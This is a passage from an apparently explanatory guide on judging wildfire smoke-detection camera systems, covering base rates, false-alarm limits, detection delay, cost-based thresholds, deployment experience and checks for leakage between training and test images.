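After the correction, a score of 0.99 becomes a 9% probability of fire, and it takes a score of 0.999 to reach 50%. The correction doesn't change how the frames rank, so it can't make a model better at distinguishing smoke from cloud, but it helps people interpret scores and choose a threshold.

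The correction for a new base rate assumes that only the proportions of fire and fire-free images have changed. Within each class, the images must look the way they did in training. Saerens and colleagues point out that this requires people to have picked the training examples by class alone, not by appearance. Developers of fire detectors routinely break that condition when they add fog, cloud and earlier false alarms to the training set. The model is then trained on fire-free images that are harder than average, and the correction gives the wrong probability even when the base rate is right. The correction also requires the model's original scores to be accurate probabilities, which raw network scores often are not.

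Saerens and colleagues also describe how to estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled images. The procedure corrects all the scores using a guess at the base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a test on artificial data with a true rate of 10%, it estimated 14.7%, and classification accuracy still rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. But an error of several percentage points would be hundreds of times larger than a base rate of 0.01%, so past fire records are a safer source for a camera network's base rate.

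### Limits of the calculation

Bayes' rule gives a long-run average, but actual days can be far from it because neighbouring frames are not independent. If a model mistakes a bank of low cloud for smoke at 9:00, it will probably do so again at 9:01. Dewangan and colleagues calculate that without the false positives from low cloud, SmokeyNet's precision would rise to 94.8%. At the same recall, that implies a false-positive rate of about 4.2%, so low cloud accounts for roughly half of the false positives. They name three sequences in which this happened. Together these would hold about 120 smoke-free frames, enough to account for nearly all the false positives from low cloud. The average of 124 false positives a day therefore probably combines many days with far fewer and some cloudy days with hundreds.

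Clustering also makes the false-positive rate uncertain, because 4,900 frames from 62 fires carry much less information than 4,900 unrelated photographs. Very low rates are hard to measure even with unrelated images. In *AI4Fire*, two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-VL, flagged none of the 84 clear frames that counted towards the score. Even if those frames were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 50 wrong flags per camera per day. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent fire-free frames with no errors.

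The calculation counts frames, whereas staff receive grouped alerts. Grouping reduces interruptions but doesn't necessarily improve precision. In Axelsson's example, grouping records in tens turns a million records into 100,000 events and 20 attack records into two attack events, so the base rate doesn't change.

The base rate also changes with the season and the hour. Dewangan and colleagues note that fires tend to recur in similar places and conditions during particular months. Suppose a camera's 53 minutes of fire a year all fall between noon and 8 p.m. in a 90-day fire season. The base rate during those hours is about one in 820, and the model with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 11%. Outside those hours, every alarm it raises is false. The false-positive rate also varies with fog, glare and low cloud. If most of the false positives come from morning fog and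 most of the fires start in the afternoon, an afternoon alert is far more likely to be real than the average alert over the year.

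## Setting requirements: delay, false alarms and the cost of errors

A buyer who knows roughly how often fire is in view can estimate how many alarms will be false. The buyer still has to decide how many false alarms are too many and how late an alert can come before it is useless. "Reliable" means very little without numerical limits for both. It is best to set these limits before looking at any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to choose limits that the favoured system already meets.

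### Counting fires and alerts instead of frames

Nobody sends a crew to a frame, so the requirements should count fire events and alerts. A fire event is one real fire, however many frames or cameras show it. An alert is one notification to a person, after the system has grouped repeats. The basic measure of nuisance is then

false alarms per camera-day = false alerts / (cameras × days)

Thirty cameras that produce 60 false alerts in ten days have a rate of 0.2.

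The number of false alarms depends heavily on the grouping rule. Muksimova and Umirzakova count each unbroken run of frames that meets the alarm condition as one false alarm, so a cloud that triggers the detector for twenty minutes without a break counts once. A cloud that triggers it five separate times within an hour counts as five false alarms under this rule, but as one under the one-hour rule that Govil and colleagues used. A contract that limits false alarms therefore has to specify the grouping rule too.

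A false-alarm requirement also has to specify the footage used for testing. Muksimova and Umirzakova measured false alarms on selected fire-free sequences in which drifting cloud, fog, dust and glare resemble smoke. This is a demanding test, but a control room can't use the resulting rate to plan staffing, because the footage doesn't represent an ordinary day on a hillside. A rate used for staffing should come from continuous, unselected footage.

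Requirements need a separate line for alerts about real but harmless smoke. *Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) describes an Australian trial of commercial tower cameras, including the FireWatch and ForestWatch systems. In Victoria, FireWatch sent 217 reports in 70 days. The researchers matched 80 of them to agency burns and fires or to private burns, and many of the rest came after the season in which burning needs a permit. Only one unplanned bushfire occurred in the Victorian part of the trial. A system can therefore identify smoke correctly in nearly every report and still find very few fires that crews need to put out.

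The buyer must also specify what size of fire the system has to detect, because a promise to detect fires within 15 km means little without it. In the same trial, the cameras detected large planned burns up to 70 km away but missed smaller ones at 10 to 20 km. Neither automatic system reported one test fire that burned an entire one-hectare plot.

### Time to detection and missed fires

For a single fire,

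time to detection = time of the first correct alert − start time

Detection delay can be measured from ignition or from the first visible smoke, and people often confuse the two. Muksimova and Umirzakova say they measure from ignition, but the time stamps in FIgLib, their main image library, count from the first visible plume. Govil and colleagues compare their median delay of 13.5 minutes with medians of 39 minutes for FireWatch and 46 for ForestWatch. They warn that the two longer figures come from fires that researchers lit, and so include the time before any smoke was visible. First visible smoke is usually the practical choice, since hardly anyone knows when a wildfire ignited.

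Delay should be measured until the alert reaches a person, so it includes any wait for several suspicious frames in a row. With one frame a minute, a rule that needs three consecutive frames can't raise an alert until two minutes after the first smoky frame. Muksimova and Umirzakova describe such a rule and report an average delay of 1.52 minutes, so either they stopped measuring before the third frame or some alarms were already under way when the smoke appeared.

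False alarms raised before a fire becomes visible can also make the average delay look better than it is. If a cloud sets off an alarm ten minutes too early and the alarm is counted as a detection, its delay is minus ten minutes, which lowers the average. Muksimova and Umirzakova exclude negative delays from their detection rate, but not from their printed formulas for average delay. A buyer should count an alert as a detection only if it comes after the first smoke and points to the right part of the picture.

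An average over detected fires has a worse flaw, which is that a system can improve it by missing the difficult ones. Two further measures deal with this. Both use a horizon, H, the delay after which an alert has no more value:

detection rate within H = fires with a correct alert within H minutes / all fires

penalised delay = average over all fires of the delay or H, whichever is smaller, with each missed fire counted as H

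Suppose two systems watch the same four fires, with a 30-minute horizon.

| | Delays in minutes | Mean over detected fires | Penalised delay | Detected within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2, 3, 5, missed | 3.3 | 10 | 75% |
| System B | 2, 3, 5, 26 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

System B matched A on three fires and also detected the fourth, yet its mean delay over detected fires is almost three times as long as A's. The penalised delay correctly ranks B ahead of A.

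The horizon sets the penalty for a miss, so the buyer should choose it with care. With a horizon of 60 minutes, A's penalised delay rises to 17.5 minutes and B's stays at 9. At 15 minutes both score 6.25, because an alert after 26 minutes then counts the same as a miss. A 15-minute horizon is reasonable in a populated area where callers usually report fires within that time, but not in a remote forest where a fire can burn unseen all afternoon. Reporting the detection rate at several horizons, such as 5, 15 and 30 minutes, avoids relying on a single one.

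Even one missed fire can affect a published average delay. SmokeyNet, the detector that Dewangan and colleagues tested on 62 fires, had an average delay of 3.12 minutes. It never detected one fire, whose smoke rose directly behind a transmission tower. If the average excludes that fire, counting it as a 40-minute delay (the length of the recording after the first smoke) raises the average to 3.7 minutes.

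### Comparing systems at the same false-alarm budget

Lowering any detector's threshold makes it faster but also increases false alarms. Dewangan and colleagues report an extreme case in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, detected fires in the SmokeyNet test set after 1.01 minutes on average, about three times as fast as SmokeyNet. Its precision was 63%, compared with SmokeyNet's 90%, and they attribute its speed to "an unacceptable amount of false positives".

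Bayes' rule shows how bad it was. About half of the test frames show smoke, so ResNet50's precision and its recall of 90% imply that it flagged roughly 52% of the smoke-free frames. A program that flagged 52% of frames at random, without looking at them, would have an average delay of

(1 − 0.52) / 0.52 ≈ 0.9 minutes

at one frame a minute. The fastest model in the comparison was no faster than a coin toss. The table repeats the calculation for some of the other models. It is rough, because real false positives come in clusters, but it separates speed that comes from recognising smoke from speed that comes from flagging everything.

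| Model | Average delay (minutes) | Precision | Implied false-positive rate | Delay of random flagging at that rate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.0 | 63% | 52% | 0.9 |
| SmokeyNet with a smaller network (MobileNetFPN) | 2.4 | 82% | 17% | 4.9 |
| SmokeyNet, standard version | 3.1 | 90% | 8.6% | 11 |
| SmokeyNet with three frames instead of two | 2.9 | 91% | 7.7% | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, an object detector | 5.0 | 81% | 13% | 6.7 |

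Faster R-CNN is worse than standard SmokeyNet because it is slower and has more false positives. The three-frame version is slightly better than the standard one on both measures, but it takes 56% more computing time per image. The figures don't show whether the smaller network is better than the standard one, because it is faster but has more false positives.

Muksimova and Umirzakova give a procedure for such cases. The tester chooses a false-alarm budget, say 0.2 per camera-day, and finds the lowest threshold at which each system stays within it. The tester then compares the systems' penalised delays and detection rates at those thresholds. Nobody can win this comparison by alarming more often. (In their own main results table, each detector has a different false-alarm rate, from 0.21 to 0.78 per camera-day, so the delays there are not directly comparable.)

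For a fair comparison, the tester should set the thresholds on one group of recordings and measure delay on another. The false-alarm limit has to apply to the whole system, including its rules for waiting and grouping, and vendors should be free to adjust those rules as well as the threshold. Repeating the comparison at a second limit is also worthwhile, because one system may be the best at two false alarms per camera-day and the worst at 0.2. A buyer whose network is about to double in size will probably need the tighter limit.

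### Deriving a threshold from costs

The budget itself has to come from somewhere. One approach is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a possible alert shows a real fire, C_false the cost of alerting when there is no fire, and C_miss the extra loss from staying silent when there is one. The expected cost of alerting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of staying silent is p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

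p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The following costs are invented. Suppose a missed fire costs $20,000 and a quick look by a member of staff costs $2. The threshold for showing someone the image is

2 / (2 + 20,000) ≈ 0.0001

or one chance in 10,000. Sending a crew to a fire that isn't there costs far more, say $2,000, and the threshold becomes

2,000 / (2,000 + 20,000) ≈ 0.09

Alerting staff and sending a crew therefore need separate thresholds. The system should show staff anything with even a small chance of being fire, and staff should send a crew only if the chance still exceeds about 9% after they have checked it. With a single threshold, an agency would either send crews out for clouds or hide faint smoke from staff who could have recognised it. In California, an officer already looks at each alert before CAL FIRE sends crews.

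The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of alerts with that p that turn out to be fires. According to Fire Safe Marin's *Fire Detection Cameras*, alerts from the ALERTCalifornia network come with a "percentage of certainty". A fire service can check this percentage by sorting past alerts into bands by certainty and comparing each band with the share of its alerts that were real fires. Using the percentage in the formula without that check would be unwise, especially if nobody has corrected it for the camera's base rate.

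The formula also gives misleading thresholds for single frames if C_miss is set to the cost of losing the fire. The camera takes another picture a minute later, so a system that misses the smoke in one frame can still catch the fire. C_miss should instead be the cost of waiting, which can be much smaller. Suppose the $20,000 loss builds up evenly over 30 minutes, and the next frame will settle whether there is a fire. Waiting for that frame costs about $667 if the fire is real. The threshold then rises from 0.01% to 0.3% for a staff check and from 9% to 75% for sending a crew. It often takes more than one extra frame to tell whether faint smoke is real, so sensible thresholds probably lie between the two values for each action.

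The formula also assumes that every check costs the same. Suppose a network has 1,000 cameras that each take a frame a minute, and 5% of frames have at least a one in 10,000 chance of showing fire. Staff would then have 72,000 images a day to look at. The first check of the morning may well cost $2, but by the thousandth, the checks leave nobody with time to look at the image that shows a fire.

### When people disagree about the costs

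A fire chief, a utility company and a finance department will rarely agree on the cost of a missed fire. They may not need to. Net benefit, a measure that medical researchers use to judge diagnostic tests, shows how far the choice depends on the answer. For fire alerts it can be written as

net benefit = fires caught in time − false alarms × (C_false / C_miss)

The result is measured in fires caught. "In time" means within the chosen horizon, so late alerts add nothing to it. With no system, the result is zero.

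Suppose two hypothetical systems, C and D, each monitor the same season, in which ten fires occur. C detects nine and raises 400 false alarms, while D detects eight and raises 50.

| Cost of a missed fire, in false alarms | Net benefit of C | Net benefit of D |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.96 | 8.00 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 7.95 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | −31 | 3.0 |

C detects one more fire but raises 350 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed fire is more than 350 times as bad as a false alarm. This holds whether the ratio is 1,000 or 10,000, so people who disagree between those two figures would still choose C. The bottom row roughly shows what happens if every alert sends out a crew at the costs above. In that case, C is much worse than having no system, but D is still worth having.

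If the ratio is in dispute, the buyer can start from the number of alerts that staff have time to check. For example, a control room that has two hours a day for checking alerts, at one minute each, can handle 120 a day, or 0.2 per camera-day on a network of 600 cameras. Real fires and permitted burns will use up part of that allowance. The tester sets each system's threshold to fit this capacity and picks the system that catches the most fires in time.

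A fixed limit on how many alerts staff can check still implies a judgement about how much worse a missed fire is than a false alarm, but people find the limit easier to discuss. If the least likely alerts that staff still check have a 1% chance of being real, the control room is acting as though a missed fire were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a missed fire is 10,000 times as bad has a good argument for more staff.

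Because false alarms cluster on cloudy days, the requirement needs an hourly limit as well as a daily average. Letting the system raise its own threshold whenever alerts pile up would protect the staff, but it would make the system least sensitive on the days with the most false alarms, some of which will also have fires.

Written down, a set of requirements might look like this (all limits are invented).

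| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Fires that count | Unplanned fires in daylight within 15 km, once they reach 100 square metres |
| Detection rate | 80% within 10 minutes of first visible smoke, 95% within 30 minutes |
| Penalised delay | At most 8 minutes, with a 30-minute horizon |
| False alarms | At most 0.2 per camera-day over a fire season, with repeats within an hour counted once |
| Alerts for permitted burns and other harmless smoke | At most 0.1 per camera-day |
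| Peak load | At most 30 alerts in any hour across the network |

### What false alarms have cost in practice

The best-known case is ForestWatch, a commercial smoke detection system that several North American agencies tried. Govil and colleagues cite an evaluation in Alberta, Canada, where the system at first raised more than 300 false alarms a day. After staff adjusted the camera settings, it raised between 10 and 30. If each check took a minute, the daily work fell from more than five hours to half an hour or less. A buyer who judged the system before the adjustment might have rejected it for a largely fixable fault, but the published figures don't show whether the new settings also made it miss more fires.

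Govil and colleagues compare ForestWatch's 10 to 30 false alarms a day in the Alberta trial with their own 0.66 per camera-day and conclude that their system is at least ten times better. They don't say how many cameras the trial used, and the comparison depends on that number. If it used one camera, their claim holds easily. If it used ten, ForestWatch would have raised one to three false alarms per camera-day, and their system would be only 1.5 to 4.5 times better. The trial's main purpose was probably not to count false alarms. *Operational trial of the Forest Watch automated wildfire smoke detection system* (Schroeder, 2004), which apparently describes the same work, lists two aims, sending the data by satellite and mounting the cameras on existing communication towers.

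*A second operational trial of the ForestWatch automated smoke-detection system* (Ault, Thomasson and Hsieh, 2005) describes a follow-up trial in Alberta with ten cameras on five towers, which ran until 2007 and covered cost and reliability as well as performance. The results belong to the provincial government. The province tested ForestWatch again in 2022, alongside five competitors, according to FPInnovations' *Rising to the challenge to detect wildfires early*.

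CAL FIRE and some local agencies in California installed ForestWatch but later abandoned it because of its high rate of false detections, Govil and colleagues report. They give no figures, so it is hard to say what rate the agencies found intolerable or whether better settings would have lowered it enough for them to keep the system. Oregon, by contrast, had about 100 ForestWatch cameras, according to a vendor's figures in Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Wildland Fire Detection Systems Give Firefighters a Leg Up*. CAL FIRE later returned to automatic detection through a trial with ALERTCalifornia, and it spent at least $24 million on expanding that camera network between 2019 and 2024, FireRescue1 reported. The newer system still sometimes mistakes dust storms and clouds for smoke.

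False alarms can also lead staff to dismiss real fires, which a count of false alarms doesn't show. In the Australian trial, company staff checked every computer alert before passing it on, and Matthews and colleagues concluded that false alarms were not a problem. But both systems missed many fires. When FireWatch reviewed its records, it found that the computer had raised an alert for 10 of 16 unreported fires and a person had dismissed it. A low false-alarm rate after the staff check may therefore hide fires that the software detected. The buyer should set limits for the software alone and for the software with its operators.

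For buildings, the natural comparison is with conventional fire alarms that call the fire service automatically. *A Comparative Performance Evaluation of YOLO-Type Detectors* (Catargiu, Cleju and Ciocoiu, 2024) says that 84% of such calls involve a real fire, and attributes the figure to the fire department of Duisburg, Germany. The paper uses it to argue that conventional detectors give many false alarms, which is odd given such a high share. The figure is also second-hand, so basing a requirement on it would be risky. A buyer can ask the local fire service how many automatic calls it attended last year, how many were fires, and what an average call-out cost. The answers would also replace the invented $2,000 in the threshold formula.

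### Whether one early catch repays many false alarms

Supporters of camera systems argue that this reasoning gives false alarms too much weight, because a large wildfire can destroy a town while checking an image costs almost nothing. At the invented costs above, catching one fire in time saves enough to pay for 10,000 unnecessary checks, or 50 million if the fire would have caused $100 million of damage.

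In March 2026, a camera in Arizona detected what became the Diamond Fire, and crews contained it at 7 acres (Pineda and Peterson, 2026, *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*). A meteorologist at the utility that runs the camera told Pineda and Peterson that alerts arrive on average about 45 minutes before the first emergency call. A CAL FIRE battalion chief described a few fires that crews had put out without anyone ever calling.

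The argument is strong as long as a person filters out false alarms before a crew is sent. At 0.2 false alarms per camera-day, a camera produces 73 a year, which cost $146 to check at $2 each. If each one sent out a crew at $2,000, they would cost $146,000. Even when a person checks every alert, staff who see thousands of false ones may stop looking carefully and miss a fire that the classifier detected early.

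The larger expense is usually the system itself. Pineda and Peterson give the price of one commercial service, Pano AI, as about $50,000 per camera per year, including a centre where analysts work around the clock. If one early alert in 20 prevents $2 million of further damage (again, both figures are invented), each early alert is worth $100,000 on average, and a camera pays for itself with one every two years. If only one in 200 does, the camera needs five a year. The argument therefore depends mainly on how often an earlier alert changes the outcome. That can't be judged from one fire that stayed small, because the Diamond Fire might have stopped at 10 acres without the camera or might have burned for a week.

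Better evidence would first measure the time gained on every fire, including those that a caller reported first. The utility's average of 45 minutes would be much less impressive if it covered only the fires that the camera detected first. The gain also depends on the place. According to Matthews and colleagues, the public or agency staff reported more than 95% of the fires known to the rural fire service in New South Wales between 2004 and 2009, and official lookouts reported less than 1%. Where people already call quickly, a camera can save little time. Pineda and Peterson add that early detection helps less when extreme winds drive a fire, as in Los Angeles in 2025, and those fires do much of the worst damage.

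The next step would be to compare how fires ended with and without the cameras. Australian research that Matthews and colleagues cite found that early containment depends on how soon crews start work, the weather, the fuel, and the size of the fire when they arrive. A fair comparison would match fires on weather, fuel and distance from the nearest crew, and count those that escaped the first attempt to contain them. It would need data from several seasons, because a few fires cause most of the losses.

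Utilities install cameras in stages, which creates the conditions for such a study. The Arizona utility had nearly 40 cameras in May 2026 and planned to have 71 by the end of the summer. It could compare areas that have cameras with similar areas that don't yet, provided it doesn't simply put the first ones where the danger is greatest. Choosing at random which of several equally dangerous areas gets cameras first would make the comparison much more convincing, at almost no extra cost.

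## Checking the image set behind the score

A buyer who has written down limits can compare them with published scores. A reader can check much of how a score was obtained from the paper and its public files, without running the model. The split between training and test images is worth checking first, because a bad split can make the score meaningless.

### The split between training and test images

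A fixed camera takes almost the same picture every minute. Suppose a developer shuffles all the frames of a video and puts 70% of them in the training set. The chance that a test frame has at least one of its two neighbours in the training set is

1 − 0.3² = 91%

The model can then score well by remembering the video. If it labels all these near-copies correctly and its overall accuracy is 97%, its accuracy on the remaining 9% of frames is only

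(0.97 − 0.91) / 0.09 ≈ 67%

This is an extreme case, but the 97% alone can't rule it out.

The remedy is to put all frames of one fire in the same set. Govil and colleagues instead left a gap between their 250 test images and the training frames of the same fires, a gap of only ten minutes, as Dewangan and colleagues point out. A young plume can change a lot in that time, so the gap does exclude the most similar frames. But the ridge and the light stay much the same, and the smoke rises from the same spot.

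Frames can be split by fire only if someone knows which fire each one shows. Lostanlen and colleagues could not split Nemo and SmokeFrames, two public sets of smoke images, this way because different views of one fire had unrelated file names. Detectors trained on Nemo and on a small version of SmokeFrames reached F1 scores of 87% and 83% on test images from the same set, which they attribute mainly to the split. That is plausible but unproven, since both sets also show large plumes, which could explain the high scores too. A bad split doesn't guarantee a high score, because the same kind of test on the full version of SmokeFrames gave 59%.

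Ideally, the split also ensures that no camera appears in both the training and test sets. A model that has seen a camera's view in training may have learned that a certain gravel road throws up dust, which won't help it elsewhere. SmokeyNet's image library, FIgLib, has 270 usable sequences from at most 101 cameras, so splitting it by fire almost certainly put some views in both sets. The resulting score is a fair guide if the vendor will retrain the model on the buyer's own cameras, but probably too high if not. Wang and colleagues split their own collection, SKLFS-WildFire, more strictly, using the cameras' administrative regions, so no test video comes from a region used in training.

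Retraining a model with its false alarms added to the training images is useful, but if those false alarms come from the test set, the test is no longer independent, even if the original split was good. Dewangan and colleagues propose dividing the held-out fires in two before retraining this way, and leaving one half untouched.

### Searching for copies

File names don't reveal every copy, so a reader with access to the images should also search for duplicates. The usual tool is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. One common version works as follows:

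1. Shrink the image to 9 by 8 grey pixels.
2. In each row, compare every pixel with its right-hand neighbour, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if not. This gives 8 × 8 = 64 bits.
3. Count the positions at which two fingerprints differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.

The 64-bit perceptual hashes of copies differ in a few bits, while those of unrelated pictures differ in about 32. A person can therefore look at all pairs of training and test images whose hashes differ in, for example, five bits or fewer. *Eyes on the Environment* (2025) reports that D-Fire includes surveillance footage as well as separate pictures, which makes it a good candidate for this check. Its 17,221 training images and 4,306 test images make about 74 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare in minutes.

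Lostanlen and colleagues used a perceptual hash to remove images from the SmokeFrames test sets that overlapped with Nemo. This method is limited on wildfire camera images because the smoke is often so small. The average plume in the Fuego set covers 0.175% of the image, about a ninth of one cell in an 8 by 8 grid, so the hash mostly reflects the landscape. It may match two frames taken months apart by the same camera, and it will miss two views of one fire from different hilltops. Fire names, dates and camera names are better evidence of overlap where they exist.

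A few test images that are copies of training images raise a classifier's score only slightly. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular image collections and found images shared between the training and test sets in all of them. The share of identical images was mostly below 3%, and that of near-identical images was as high as 7%. If a model labels 90% of new images correctly, and 7% of the test images are near-copies that it always gets right, it scores 90.7% instead of 90%. Splitting a video between the training and test sets is far worse, because nearly every test frame may then have a near-copy in the training set.

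The same study found test images in the huge collections that developers use to pretrain models. Outsiders usually can't inspect a general-purpose AI model's training images, so the best precaution is to test on images of recent fires.

### Clues other than fire

A model can also score well by detecting something that happens to accompany fire in the image set. Dewangan and colleagues describe two earlier test sets, of 10 and 24 videos, in which each video showed smoke either throughout or not at all. A model could do well on these sets by recognising the place. FIgLib avoids this by showing the same view before and after the smoke appears.

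Steerable cameras can introduce another clue, because a centred, enlarged view suggests that somebody has already found the fire. In SmokeFrames, some cameras turned to centre the plume, and Nemo includes footage taken after the camera had zoomed in.

*AI4Fire*, the October 2026 test of general-purpose models, shows how easily such a clue gets into a careful design. The researchers took 28 camera sequences of 17 fires from January to September 2026. They chose eight frames from each sequence, four from before the first visible smoke (at 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes) and four from after it (at 5, 15, 25 and 40 minutes). Six models judged the frames without training on the task: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick.

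The classifiers had few false positives and a single-frame recall of 51% to 64%, averaged over the four times after the smoke appeared. Five minutes after it appeared, recall was only 25% to 50%. Each classifier detected smoke at least once in 20 to 24 of the 28 sequences.

The researchers then gave each of the six models a second picture for comparison, the frame from 40 minutes before the smoke, and recall rose for all of them. But this reference frame was 9 to 30 minutes older than the clear frames and 44 to 80 minutes older than the smoke frames. The time gap alone was therefore enough to sort all 196 frames correctly, and every frame had its capture time printed along the top.

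A very simple program exposed the problem by measuring the average difference in brightness between the two pictures and reporting smoke if the difference was large. Moving shadows and clouds counted as much as a plume, but the program still did fairly well because a scene changes more in an hour than in ten minutes. On clear frames, its false-positive rate rose from 29% when the pictures were ten minutes apart to 57% when they were thirty minutes apart.

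For a second run, the researchers matched the gaps, masked the printed times and stopped telling the models that the reference frame came from before the fire.

| | First design | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the reference frame, for clear frames | 9–30 minutes | 10, 20 or 30 minutes |
| Age of the reference frame, for smoke frames | 44–80 minutes | 10, 20 or 30 minutes |
| Accuracy of the simple program on the same 168 frames | 72.6% | 53.6% |
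| Average gain in the six models' recall from the reference frame | 8.1 points | 6.3 points |

Half of the 168 frames showed smoke, so 53.6% is close to guessing. The models kept most of their gain, and their drop of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance. They were probably comparing the pictures, while the simple program was mostly measuring elapsed time. In the second run, the reference frames for smoke still came from later in each sequence than those for clear frames, so the light may have provided a clue. The single-frame results don't depend on the gap, and masking the clock hardly changed them.

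The researchers found a cruder giveaway in Mesogeos, a public data set for forecasting fire danger. One column is above zero for every case with a fire and for none without. (The published forecasts left that column out.)

Any developer can run a similar check by building a predictor that can't detect smoke, for example one that uses only the time of day, the average brightness, the image size or the camera's name. If it does clearly better than always choosing the more common class, something besides fire distinguishes the two classes, and a more powerful model may have learned to use it too.

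### Who decided when the smoke began

Labels need the same scrutiny, because some come from a rule that nobody checked against the pictures. *AI4Fire* also used WildFireVQA, a set of questions about drone images of burns, in which many answers depend on the highest temperature in a thermal image. If that temperature is below 200 °C, the answer is "no fire" or "smouldering". In 67 of the 738 frames from one burn, the recorded maximum is exactly 187.424 °C, apparently because the equipment or software cut off higher values. The original image collection labels all 67 as fire, and a visual check found smoke plumes and burning lines. Applying the temperature rule to these frames produced 603 faulty answers. On four of the test questions that used the frames, all six models gave a different answer from the official one, so they lost marks where the answer key was probably wrong.

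Images from a fixed camera are hard to label because someone has to decide when the smoke starts. For FIgLib, an expert used the later frames in each sequence to trace the smoke back to its first appearance. This gives an accurate starting time, but that time may be a few minutes earlier than anyone watching live could have noticed the smoke. If a detector reports no smoke during those minutes, it is marked wrong for missing something a person would also have missed.

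Late labels have the opposite effect, turning correct detections into false positives. If a sequence has 40 clear frames and 41 smoke frames, one a minute, and the smoke labels start five minutes late, five smoke frames are labeled clear. A perfect detector would then get five false positives out of 45 frames labeled clear, or 11%, which is higher than SmokeyNet's estimated false-positive rate of about 9%. Lostanlen and colleagues found such delays in SmokeFrames, where their detector marked smoke in the right place before the official label began.

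Dewangan and colleagues tested how much hindsight matters by showing three experienced lab members one frame from each of the 62 test sequences, together with the frame before it. The lab members' average recall was 74.4%, about the same as SmokeyNet's 76.5%, and their accuracy was 78.5%, compared with SmokeyNet's 83.5%. Dewangan and colleagues write in the paper's summary that the model rivals human performance.

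The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because it uses only 62 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way. The viewers' average scores also imply that around 70% of their images showed smoke, compared with 51% of the full test set. With the full set's mix, the same viewers would have scored about 81%. Still, the test shows that a quarter of the smoke frames are very hard to recognise without hindsight, so readers should be suspicious of 99% recall on such frames.

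When several people label an image, they will sometimes disagree. Simple agreement is a poor measure if smoke is rare: two people who each mark a random 5% of images as smoke agree on 90.5% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha measures agreement between labelers and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labels. Lostanlen and colleagues had five volunteers label each image. They call the resulting alpha satisfactory but don't report its value.

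A reader should also check whether doubtful images were removed, because removing them makes the test easier. Dewangan and colleagues left out 16 sequences in which it was questionable whether smoke was present, and *AI4Fire* used no frames within three minutes of the first smoke. Both choices make the labels more reliable, but a live system has to classify such frames.

Lostanlen and colleagues collected much of their footage by running an existing detector on live cameras and keeping any footage that scored above 0.2, plus the 15 minutes before and after it. A fire that the detector missed entirely could not enter the collection this way, so recall measured on such footage is probably too high, especially for new models that share the old detector's weaknesses.

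### Where the fire-free images come from

Some test sets contain hardly any fire-free images, so a model could classify all of them correctly and still have a high false-positive rate. The last column of the table shows how high that rate could be, at 95% confidence, if the images were independent.

| Test set | Images with fire or smoke | Fire-free images | Possible false-positive rate after no errors |
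|---|---|---|---|
| AiForMankind | 279 | 14 | 19% |
| Fuego | 151 | 15 | 18% |
| Nemo | 175 | 25 | 11% |
| PyroNear still images | 270 | 38 | 8% |
| D-Fire | 2,301 | 2,005 | 0.15% |

The first four sets are meant for object detectors, and precision on them mainly measures whether the boxes fall on the smoke. It is a poor measure of how often a hillside without fire would set off an alarm. A set in which every image shows fire would be even worse, since a program that always reports fire would score 100%. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models* (Ide and Yang, 2024) describes a flame detector that reportedly scored extremely high and was trained on 1,723 images, all of which showed fire.

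Where there are enough fire-free images, their difficulty largely decides the score. Suppose a model wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary frames and 20% of hard negatives, the fire-free frames that resemble fire. Its false-positive rate is

0.5% if the test has no hard negatives

2.5% if a tenth of the fire-free frames are hard

10.3% if half of them are

All three figures are for the same model, so a developer should report the rate separately for ordinary and difficult frames and say how the difficult ones were chosen.

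Each common source of fire-free images has its own bias. Nemo's 260 added fire-free pictures are random images from the internet, and few are likely to resemble a hillside in fog. According to Sandireddy, D-Fire's fire-free images often show scenes that people could mistake for fire or smoke. FIgLib's clear frames come from the 40 minutes before a fire, so they show realistic views but omit days without a fire, such as those in a foggy winter week.

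Wang and colleagues added false detections from well-known detectors, including YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, to SKLFS-WildFire. The test set is large and difficult, with 47,147 fire-free images and 3,588 with smoke. When they compared eight detectors on it, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN came last, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.59 and 0.60, while the other six scored between 0.68 and 0.90. These two may simply be worse, but a test made partly from a detector's own mistakes is bound to be harder for that detector than for its rivals. A fairer test would collect false alarms from all the systems in the comparison, or from none.

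The choice of fire-free examples also matters in training. Wang and colleagues' detector learns from many small areas within each image, most of which contain no smoke. Its ROC area was 0.847 when the fire-free areas were chosen at random, but fell to 0.783 when they were the most confusing ones from all images. This is probably because smoke has no clear edge, so the most confusing "fire-free" areas often contain thin smoke just outside the hand-drawn box. The best result, 0.900, came from taking confusing areas only from images without any smoke and adding a few random fire-free areas from images with smoke.

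### How many fires the score rests on

SmokeyNet's 4,900 or so test frames come from only 62 sequences, and a model's errors within one sequence tend to go together. Statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of images = number of images / design effect

Here m is the number of frames per fire, about 79, and ρ measures how strongly the model's correct and incorrect results are correlated within a fire. ρ is 0 if results for frames of the same fire are no more alike than results for frames of different fires, and 1 if the model gets each fire entirely right or entirely wrong. The table applies the formula to SmokeyNet's accuracy of 83.5%.

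| ρ | Effective number of images | Uncertainty in accuracy (95%) |
|---|---|---|
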